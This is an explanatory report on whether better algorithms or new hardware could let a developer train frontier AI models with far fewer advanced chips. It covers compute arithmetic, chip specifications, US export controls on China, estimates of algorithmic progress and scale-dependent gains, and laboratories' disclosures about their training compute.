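# Whether a technological shortcut could replace large numbers of advanced chips in AI training

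## What a shortcut would have to replace

Companies train the most capable AI models on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running together for months. A technical advance that made most of those chips unnecessary would matter to any company, university or government that is short of them. Much of the debate is about China, because the United States restricts China's access to the best chips, and that policy would lose most of its effect if developers could do without them. In this debate, a "shortcut" means an advance that lets a developer with far fewer or far worse chips match the best models available at the time. To judge whether one is likely, it helps to know what the chips do during training and how many a leading model needs.

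### The arithmetic of a training run

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first and usually longest stage of training, called pretraining, the model processes text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts the next token, and a program compares the prediction with the real text, then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Later stages adjust the same parameters further, for instance by rewarding the model's successful attempts at tasks.

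Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition. To process one token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to change the parameter costs about four more. This gives a rule of thumb for pretraining:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A model with 400 billion parameters that learns from 42 trillion tokens needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4.2 × 10^13), or about 10^26 FLOP. Many current models activate only some of their parameters for each token, in which case only the active parameters go into the formula.

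The chips have to supply that number of operations, and a second formula describes how they do it:

training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation × time

The usual yardstick for chip speed is Nvidia's H100, first shipped in 2022. Analysts often convert a mixed stock of chips into "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s with the same total theoretical speed. An H100 can in theory do 989 trillion operations a second. The share of that speed that a real workload achieves is called utilisation. At 40% utilisation, an H100 does about 396 trillion operations a second, or about 3.1 × 10^21 over 90 days. A training run of 10^26 operations would therefore need about 32,500 H100s to finish in that time.

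If the developer can only get chips half as fast, the same run takes 65,000 of them. If the weaker chips also spend more time waiting for data, so that utilisation falls to 20%, it takes 130,000. If each chip draws 700 watts, as the H100 does, the power for the chips alone rises from about 23 megawatts to 91.

A developer could also train for longer on fewer chips. About 8,000 H100s would finish the original run in a year, four times as long as it first took. But the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date, would advance during that year, so the model would be correspondingly dated when it came out.

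### What makes a chip good

An AI chip's quality depends on more than raw speed. The processor does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it hold the parameters and feed them to it quickly. Links carry data between chips. All of these parts need electricity and cooling, so the energy each operation uses limits how much computing a site can do. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, collected the specifications of the leading Western and Chinese chips, four of which appear below.

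| Chip | Year | Speed (trillion operations/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link bandwidth (GB/s) | Power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | 40 or 80 | 1.5 | 600 | 400 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 989 | 80 or 96 | 3.3 | 900 | 700 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 192 | 8.0 | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | 752 | 128 | 3.2 | 540 | 700 |

The memory column matters because a processor can only work on data that has reached it. An H100 can do 989 trillion operations a second but fetch only 3.3 trillion bytes from memory, so it needs to do about 300 operations per byte to stay fully busy. Large matrix multiplications easily exceed that. Other training steps, such as updating the parameters, fall short, so a faster processor with the same memory wouldn't speed them up.

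Links between chips matter because no large model fits on one chip, and chips sit idle when slow links delay the data they need. During training, a standard setup stores around 16 bytes for each parameter (the parameter itself, the proposed change to it and some running averages). The 400-billion-parameter model above therefore needs 6.4 trillion bytes, the memory of about 80 H100s. Those 80 chips must exchange results at every step, and the 400 or so such groups in a cluster of 32,500 chips must then combine their proposed changes to the parameters.

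The quantities in the second formula multiply together, but they also affect one another. Adding chips to make up for poor ones increases both the traffic between chips and the number of breakdowns. If each chip fails once in 50,000 hours, a cluster of 32,500 chips has a failure about every hour and a half, and a cluster of 130,000 has one about every 23 minutes. Unless the engineers handle both problems well, utilisation falls and the developer needs still more chips. Blablová and Rahman observe that large clusters of Huawei chips have historically had poor utilisation, as one would expect from their weaker links and less mature software.

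### How large the runs have become

The compute used in frontier training runs has grown at a steady rate. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which uses data from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the training compute of notable models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives 4.2-fold a year for frontier runs since 2018, which is a doubling about every six months.

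The highest current estimate is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Under the worked example's assumptions, that would take about 305,000 H100s running for 90 days. OpenAI used fewer, newer chips. When it released Astra in September, it said the training run was its largest ever and used more than 100,000 GPUs (the usual type of AI chip) at one site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) reports that the chips came from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, and that OpenAI's plans for what follows involve 400,000 GPUs. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 B200s would need about four months to do 9.4 × 10^26 operations. That is a plausible length for a training run, but it doesn't confirm the estimate, which may itself be based on the number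 of chips.

These estimates are rough. When a developer publishes no figure, the database's maintainers often work back from the hardware and how long it ran, and they have to guess the utilisation. For example, leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* indicate that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its 2023 model, on around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. At full theoretical speed, those chips would have done about 6.4 × 10^25 operations; at 30% utilisation, they would have done 1.9 × 10^25, and at 50%, 3.2 × 10^25. The database also counts operations the same way whatever their numerical precision. Many chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so two runs with the same FLOP figure can need quite different numbers of chips.

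Missing figures are a bigger problem than errors. About half of the 1,102 notable models in the database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train its Claude models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed compute estimates, responded in a comment under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, by cutting an earlier guess for one family of Claude models from about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute to 25,000. Even an informed outsider can evidently be wrong by a factor of two or more. The long-term trend is much more reliable than any single estimate, because an error of that size is small compared with growth of several hundredfold over a few years.

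These figures all cover only the final training run. A developer also needs chips for experiment compute, the computing power used to find and test methods before that run, and for serving the finished model to users afterwards. A developer that could train a frontier model on a tenth of the usual chips would still need additional chips for these two purposes.

### What the export controls restrict

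Export controls, the US and allied rules on selling advanced chips, memory and chipmaking tools to China, limit both the quality and the quantity of chips available there. According to McGuire, the United States has generally barred exports to China of AI chips as capable as the A100 or better since October 2022. Chinese firms may not have advanced AI chips made at foreign factories such as those of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. Chinese factories also cannot buy the best tools, which keeps them at an older process node (a generation of chip manufacturing, named in nanometres, with smaller numbers for denser transistors). The controls have covered HBM as well since December 2024. Renting chips abroad stayed legal for longer, but a rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides significant computing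 power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". That works out at only about 760 H100s. But in December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales to China of Nvidia's H200, essentially an H100 with better memory. Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026) reported that by the following July a US official was telling Congress that very few had arrived. The same official later pressed staff to speed up the approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

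The United States has received 72% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide since 2022, and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

### What counts as a shortcut

Training keeps getting more efficient without anyone finding a shortcut. Suppose every developer learns of a new method that halves the compute needed for a given result. A developer with 10,000 chips can now do what used to take 20,000, and one with 300,000 can do what used to take 600,000. Both have improved, but the larger developer's advantage is still 30 to 1.

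A little notation makes the difference precise. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance, and effective compute is training compute multiplied by that efficiency. If effective compute alone determined how capable a model is (a simplification, but a useful one), a developer with less compute would match the leader only when

follower's efficiency ÷ leader's efficiency = leader's compute ÷ follower's compute

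To match the leader with a tenth of the compute, a follower needs methods ten times as efficient as those the leader uses today. A tenfold gain over the leader's methods from three years ago is ordinary progress and would not close the gap. An advance in algorithms is therefore a shortcut only if the leader can't copy it, or if extra compute beyond some modest amount stops improving its results. An advance in hardware has to increase the follower's actual computing power, either by making weak chips usable in enormous numbers or by replacing them with another device.

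Some people who ask whether China can build advanced AI without advanced chips want to know whether a developer with few chips can reach a *fixed level* of capability, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon. Others want to know whether it can match the *frontier of the day*, which matters in commercial or military competition. Hampton (2025), in *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?*, makes the same distinction between absolute and relative capabilities, and argues that whether the chip controls succeed depends on which of them policymakers care about.

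A developer with less compute could eventually reach any fixed level of capability without ever reaching the frontier. The Washington think tank CNAS calculated that at current trends, as algorithms and hardware both improve, the cost of training a model of any given capability falls by a factor of about 1,000 in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget can afford to match the leader's present model in a little over three years. A developer that can't buy the newer hardware gets only the algorithmic part of the saving and waits longer. But if frontier runs keep growing more than fourfold a year, the leader will by then be using roughly a hundred times as much compute as it does now, and the follower will never catch up. On similar grounds, Hampton thought it possible that better algorithms alone could bring China within a few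 years to the equivalent of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold at which a 2023 US executive order required companies to report their models.

### The case against a shortcut

Analysts who doubt that a shortcut is coming rarely set out their whole argument in one place. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Known gains in algorithms lower the compute that a given result requires, but they do not remove the advantage of using more.
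2. Those gains spread, and developers with more chips benefit from them at least as much.
3. A developer without access to the best chips cannot get weaker ones in sufficient volume to make up the difference.
4. New kinds of hardware are years away from training a frontier model.

The first evidence for the claim about scale is the history of AI training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on how regulators might use compute, describes general-purpose models as becoming more capable through ever larger training runs. At least one notable exception shows that a company can sometimes advance the frontier with a smaller run. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, though probably with more in total once experiments are included. Epoch also predicted that OpenAI's next flagship model would go back to using more, and it did: Astra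 is OpenAI's largest run to date.

Some gains may also favour large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes innovations that help little or not at all in small runs but more as compute increases. In an example with invented numbers, a technique cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25. Such an advance widens the gap between a developer with few chips and one with many, even if both adopt it on the same day.

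Methods spread through papers, researchers who change employers, and products that rivals can study. A leader that learns of a better method can apply it to its larger stock of chips. Finding new methods takes chips too. Hampton mentions a Chinese laboratory that was working on techniques similar to those behind Sora, OpenAI's video generator, but could apply them only to clips a few seconds long because it lacked the computing power.

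McGuire argues that a country needs both high-quality chips and very large numbers of them. Huawei openly plans to offset weaker chips with larger numbers, but even on McGuire's generous assumptions, its 2026 output would provide only about 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's. The weakness of the premise is that it depends on factories and policy, which can both change. For example, McGuire estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power in one year than its own industry could supply in any year before 2028 or 2029.

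The claim about new hardware is a forecast about engineering. A device that computes with light, for example, has to work outside the laboratory, and then it needs factories, memory, software and links between devices. The software alone can take a long time to develop. Huawei introduced the programming framework for its conventional digital chips in 2019, but Blablová and Rahman reported in 2025 that developers still often described it as unstable and poorly documented. Software for a chip that works on different principles would presumably be harder to develop.

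### The case for one

People who think a shortcut is possible can start from the same arithmetic, because nothing in the formula for training compute requires an H100. A commentary in Fortune (2025) argues that advanced chips simply reduce the cost of AI by letting a developer use fewer of them, and that there are other ways to reduce it. On this view, the 130,000 weak chips of the worked example are an expense that a government can pay if it cares enough. The expense may be smaller than the number of chips suggests. When Huawei's Ascend 910B came out in 2022, it had somewhat over a third of the H100's theoretical speed at somewhat over a third of the price, so a buyer got about the same speed per dollar, although the chip's slower memory and links made it less useful for large runs. Blablová and Rahman, who are generally sceptical, accept that Chinese developers can train frontier models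 on inferior hardware, but expect the extra cost to put China at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how large the extra cost would be and whether enough chips exist to buy at any price.

A deeper objection is that the doubters extrapolate from known methods. Hampton points out that a single innovation can change the course of the field, and cites an estimate that the transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) accounts for a fifth of the algorithmic progress in language models since 2017. A trend line drawn before the transformer was invented would not have included it. The next such invention does not have to come from the developer with the most chips. McGuire, who argues for the controls, grants that China equals or surpasses the United States in research talent and algorithmic innovation. Hampton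 thinks a Chinese leap is possible but not likely, noting that Western laboratories have made most of the recent breakthroughs.

Methods do not always spread quickly. The leading companies now keep much of their research secret, and a laboratory with few chips could do the same with a discovery. If the secret held for a year, the laboratory might match the frontier for that year. A shortage of chips may also lead it to look for savings that a richer competitor has no pressing reason to find. Both points suggest that gains tend to reach the leader in time but may not always do so, though neither shows that a shortcut exists.

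How much a failed premise matters depends on whether the goal is to reach a fixed level of capability or to catch up with the frontier. For a fixed level, it hardly matters whether methods spread. Someone else's better model doesn't stop a developer from building a dangerous one, and ordinary progress may get the developer there without a breakthrough. At the frontier, a hundredfold improvement in algorithms would not be enough to catch up if the leaders could adopt it within months and still gain from their extra chips. New hardware has the same problem, because a leader can also buy or copy a better device unless its inventor controls the supply.

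## How far better algorithms have cut the compute needed

Developers need far less training compute for a given result than they did ten years ago. People who doubt that a shortcut is coming accept this, but argue that extra compute is still just as much of an advantage when algorithms improve. Whether they are right depends on how large the savings have been and whether new methods help small training runs as much as large ones.

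### Measuring the saving

Researchers measure a new method by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to match an older method's result. If the old method reaches a certain score with 10^20 FLOP and the new one reaches it with 2.5 × 10^19, the gain is 4. The score is often the pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text.

Quoting a single number takes for granted that small and large runs save equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, dropped that assumption and treated the gain as a function of compute. For an old method A and a new method A′, their gain function f satisfies, for every amount of compute C,

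performance of A′ with compute C ÷ f(C) = performance of A with compute C

"Method" here covers everything except the compute itself, such as the network's design, the rule for adjusting parameters and the balance between model size and data. The gain is scale-dependent if f(C) rises with C, as in Davidson's invented example, but not if f(C) has the same value, such as 4, at every C. If the old method stops improving at some level of performance, no amount of compute lets it match the new method above that level, so the gain there has no finite value.

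Researchers estimate f in two ways. Some collect past models and work out how fast the compute needed to reach a given score has fallen. This captures everything the field did, but developers were adding compute while they improved their methods, so the two effects are hard to separate. Others train models with and without a particular innovation. This isolates the innovation's effect, but large runs are too expensive for most researchers.

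Estimates of algorithmic progress can depend heavily on the target accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated that the compute needed to train an image classifier to 60% accuracy had halved every 7.7 months. The same kind of calculation for 88% accuracy gave a halving time of about three weeks.

### Estimates from past models

The best-known estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a standard formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

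loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. They then assumed that progress makes every model behave as if it had more parameters and data than it has, by a factor that grows exponentially with its publication date. Fitted to 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, the formula implied that the compute needed for a given loss had halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

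That trend, extended over 2014 to 2023, gives a total saving of about 22,000-fold, a figure that later papers often quote for 2012 to 2023. Over the same period, the physical compute used in training runs grew about a million-fold. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues warned that they had not seen a saving of even 10,000-fold between any two models in their data. They also tried versions of the formula in which the exponents α and β change over time, which would make gains depend on scale. Those versions fitted almost as well, so they could not tell from the historical data whether small runs had benefited as much as large ones.

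Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a more basic problem. If the size of the datasets developers choose is correlated with the quality of their methods, a statistical fit will misjudge how much extra data helps by itself. The fitted exponent for data was only about 0.04, which looked too low compared with experiments that held the algorithm fixed. Calculating the rate of progress involves dividing by this exponent, so too low a value makes progress look too fast, by a factor of about nine on Whitfill's first-pass estimate. Taken literally, that correction would lengthen the halving time from eight months to about six years. Anson Ho, first author of the paper that estimated eight months, conceded in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the objection might be devastating.

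A newer estimate uses ability at a wide range of tasks instead of loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. They then related a model's capability to its training compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

The slope k measures how much capability a developer gains from extra compute, and b reflects the quality of its algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation differ in size but share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

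The estimates are very uncertain. Taking k from the first Llama generation alone gives fivefold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 10. Llama 2 gives fourfold (1 to 10) and Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold (7 to 50). Together, the intervals run from no progress to fiftyfold a year.

The formula also keeps k the same for all methods, so a better algorithm raises b by the same amount for everyone, and the saving is the same at 10^21 FLOP as at 10^25. Ho, Denain and colleagues call this a crucial shortcoming of their approach and say they had too little data on models of different sizes to test this assumption.

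Other estimates fall in the same broad range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of about threefold based on the falling price of using open models. Ho's best guess in the review for Epoch AI is about tenfold a year, including later stages of training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. But Ho finds such rates suspicious. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so tenfold a year would make its methods about a million times as efficient, even though the two designs are not very different. Ho suggests that better training data and gains that grow with compute each explain part of this discrepancy.

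### What the individual innovations contributed

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold saving component by component. They ran ablations on a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one modern component at a time with an older one and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

Most of the savings were modest. A newer activation function (the simple non-linear step between layers) cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding each word's position cut it by 1.44. Moving normalization, the step that keeps the network's internal numbers at a steady size, from after attention to before it gave a factor of 1.87, while simplifying that step gave only 1.09. AdamW, the usual rule for adjusting parameters, gave 1.67 over a simpler rule. The schedule for reducing the size of those adjustments during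 training made a difference of less than 5%.

These gains also overlap. When the researchers reversed four of the changes at once, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, compared with the 3.55 times expected from multiplying the separate gains. An LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language before transformers, needed 7.9 times as much compute as the full modern transformer, compared with an expected 21.7 times. They think this is because an old part works worse in a modern model than it did with other parts from its own time. Replacing a single modern part with an old one therefore exaggerates the modern part's contribution, so multiplying gains that were tested individually overstates the total.

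Several innovations were too hard to test at this size, so the researchers took estimates from other papers. These were about twofold for mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token), threefold for better data, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

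Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing factor in the change from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a summary of what it has read. A transformer lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones, through a mechanism called attention. The researchers trained a series of each on text from the web. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. The final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100s, a chip two generations older than the H100.

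The transformer's advantage grew as the target became harder. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the irreducible minimum, and 29 times as much to reach a loss 2.5 above it. Extending the fitted curves to the compute of a notable training run in 2017, the year the transformer appeared, gives a gain of about 77 times. Reversing the later refinements to the transformer, or switching to the simpler rule for adjusting parameters, barely changed how quickly loss fell with compute.

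A second scale-dependent gain came from correcting mistaken advice about how to divide extra compute between model size and training data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend it mostly on larger models. On their formula, a developer with 100 times as much compute should use about 29 times as many parameters and only 3.5 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that both should grow equally, by a factor of ten each in this example. The new balance is known as Chinchilla, after their model. The two recipes perform about equally well near the scale Kaplan's team had tested, but the Chinchilla recipe does better in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching to it cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22, which they take as the compute of a notable run in 2023. This estimate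 assumes that developers had been following Kaplan's advice, and for many models nobody outside the companies knows whether they had.

At that 2023 scale, the whole reconstruction looks like this:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Gains that do not depend on scale | 2.6 | 12% |
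| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the factors multiply. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. A factor of about 6.5 out of the original 22,000 remains unexplained, and the researchers suggest that better data, errors in their curves and many small innovations may explain it.

### Why the same method saves more in a bigger run

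The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted show where scale dependence comes from. If L is the loss above the irreducible minimum and C is training compute, then

LSTM: L = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

early transformer: L = 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

The exponent decides how quickly extra compute pays off. Ten times as much compute cuts L by about 14% for the LSTM and about 19% for the transformer. To find the gain, set the two losses equal and solve for the compute that the LSTM would need to match a transformer trained with C. The answer is (39.7/74.9)^(1/0.067) × C^(0.089/0.067). Dividing by C gives

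gain ≈ 0.000077 × C^0.33

With equal exponents, C would drop out and the gain would be a constant. Here it roughly doubles each time compute grows tenfold.

| Training compute (FLOP) | LSTM's L | Transformer's L | Compute an LSTM needs to match the transformer (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 3.36 | 2.82 | 1.4 × 10^17 | 14 |
| 10^18 | 2.47 | 1.87 | 6 × 10^19 | 60 |
| 10^20 | 1.81 | 1.24 | 3 × 10^22 | 280 |
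| 10^22 | 1.33 | 0.83 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1,300 |

Switching from LSTMs to transformers yields a larger gain for developers with more compute. The switch improves results as much as a 60-fold increase in compute would for a developer with 10^18 FLOP, and as much as a 1,300-fold increase would for one with 10^22 FLOP. If both switch, the larger developer's lead, measured in LSTM compute, grows from 10,000-fold to about 200,000-fold. Below around 3 × 10^12 FLOP, LSTMs would be the better choice.

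The gap in loss between the two developers, however, shrinks slightly, from 1.14 to 1.05. The curves do not show how loss translates into ability, so it is unclear whether the poor developer has fallen further behind in a way users would notice. But after the switch, it still needs 10,000 times its present compute to match the rich developer.

Because the advantage of transformers over LSTMs grows with scale, a developer that has used transformers since 2017 and keeps adding compute will see that advantage grow every year, even if nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The efficiency of the series grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it does not grow when measured against ordinary transformers, because they assume a constant twofold gain over those. Some of the apparent progress in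 algorithms therefore comes from growth in compute, and a developer whose compute stays the same does not get that part.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) estimates, from figures in an earlier version of Gundlach's paper, that algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 for developers that kept pace with the growth of compute, but only 155-fold for a developer that stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to transformers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. In that case, once A exceeds T, better algorithms don't raise capability until compute grows again.

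### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

These estimates all rely on very small training runs, the largest of which used roughly 10^17 FLOP. Extending the curves to the 2023 scale means extrapolating by a factor of about 100,000. Even the 29-fold figure seems to depend partly on extrapolation. The largest LSTM took about 10^17 FLOP to train, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, but its fitted curve reaches the tighter target only at several times that amount.

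Small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated gain when it is extrapolated this far. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction while keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed. The total gain, originally 3,360, ranged from 485 to 35,860, and the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of it in every case. The statistical uncertainty is much smaller than 25%, with intervals of at most 0.001 on each exponent, but those intervals do not cover mistakes in the set-up.

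The most likely mistake in the experiments is that the LSTM was poorly tuned. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and have published little about scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the LSTM's gap with the transformer. However, the models processed only 128 tokens at a time, and the gap would probably be wider on longer stretches of text.

An independent comparison suggests that Gundlach's curves may rise too steeply. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) used the translation results in the original transformer paper to estimate a 20- to 50-fold gain over the best earlier systems, in runs of around 10^19 FLOP. Gundlach's curves, extended to that scale, give a gain of well over 100-fold. The comparison is loose because the task was different and some of the earlier systems were not LSTMs, but it is a reason to treat the 352-fold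 figure as no more than a rough guess.

The evidence that scaling exponents differ between designs is stronger than the evidence for any particular total saving in compute. Droppo and Elibol had already found steeper scaling curves for transformers than for LSTMs in speech models. But several older studies found that changing the network or the training rule made little difference to the exponent. Gundlach et al.'s results partly agree, since most of the refinements they tested did not change it. The 	savings may therefore depend on scale for a few large design changes but not for routine improvements.

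Algorithmic gains that grow with compute may also take other forms, since the researchers studied only pretraining up to 2023. Forethought cites later work in which the gain from mixture-of-experts designs also increases with compute, and thinks the same is probably true of reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its successful attempts at tasks. Nobody has yet measured how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute. In the review for Epoch AI, however, Ho notes that models had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

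### Gains that reach small training runs

A developer with little compute would benefit most from methods that work at any size. Sanderson and colleagues call these compute-independent advances and argue that hardware controls cannot stop progress from them. They tested several on copies of OpenAI's old GPT-2 design, in versions with about 50 million and about 110 million parameters. They trained each model for 50,000 steps and calculated the gain by dividing the number of steps the unmodified model took by the number the modified one needed to reach the same loss.

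| Change to the model | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (keeps internal numbers at a steady size) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (mark the position of each word) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention (reads and writes memory less often) | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (stores less for each token) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
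| Sparse attention (looks at only some earlier tokens) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues had expected the last two to help only large models, and both made training the small model less efficient. The first three helped even at the smaller size, which supports the claim that a developer with few chips can benefit from new algorithms. But the combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that decline is real, these methods help small runs more than large ones, and would slightly narrow the gap between a poor developer and a rich one.

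Two model sizes are too few to establish such a trend, and Sanderson and colleagues did not have the budget to train the models to completion. Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a lower loss than the unmodified version. By the paper's definition, the gain should therefore be at least 1, but the reported figure is 0.96.

FlashAttention can reduce the number of chips needed for training while leaving the number of operations almost unchanged. It cut training time from 106 minutes to 83 in the smaller model, and from 484 to 320 in the larger one, because the processor spent less time waiting for memory. In the formula for a training run, it raises utilisation rather than reducing training compute. Estimates that count only FLOP leave out this kind of saving, which is valuable to a developer whose chips have slow memory. But the method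 relies on the particular memory layout of modern GPUs, so engineers may have to rework it for other chips.

Better data may reduce the compute needed for small runs by more. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP, combining public training recipes and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests instead of on loss, which is not comparable across different texts. At the largest budget, six years of better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and six years of better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. As in Gundlach's ablations, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. The newest recipe and the newest data together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, while multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold.

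Patel and Han think their figures understate progress at the frontier, where long texts and unstable training make recipe improvements more valuable. They also think data filtering may help small models most, because a large model has room to learn from poor text too. Forethought mentions a paper that found this pattern. Filtering improved results at low compute, but with enough compute it was best not to filter.

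If the compute needed for a given result falls sixfold a year, a developer whose compute never grows would wait about 15 months for a tenfold saving. At the 1.57-fold a year that Patel and Han measured in small runs, the wait would be about five years.

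## Whether cheaper training runs mean fewer chips

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP each. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, 32,500 H100s could finish such a run in 90 days. OpenAI's Astra run would need more than nine times as many chips to finish in the same time. If a frontier model can be trained with so little compute, a developer with few chips is much closer to the leaders than the trend in the largest runs suggests. But the final training run uses only some of a laboratory's chips, and Anthropic's total spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year.

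### What Anthropic disclosed

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses how laboratories might agree to slow down and which measurements such an agreement could use. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the article, Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have dominated the growth in model capabilities in the past few years. Total training compute has therefore become a much poorer guide to a model's ability than pretraining loss. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even while doing research as fast as it can, provided that research productivity keeps rising.

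That prediction conflicts with the expectation that frontier runs will keep growing. But Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

Sam McCandlish made the same disclosure on social media and later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage, as backslashN noted. The total would therefore still include any work Anthropic moved out of pretraining. IT之家 reports that McCandlish also thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, although Anthropic has no access to their figures.

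The published statements give no number for any named model. They put the smaller runs below 10^26 operations, in many cases "considerably less", but don't give exact amounts. They don't specify the numerical precision, which affects how many chips a given number of operations requires. It is also unclear how work that one model does for another is counted. A developer can use a large model to write training text for a smaller one, or use distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The smaller model's own run may then appear to use little compute, even though it depended on a run that used much more.

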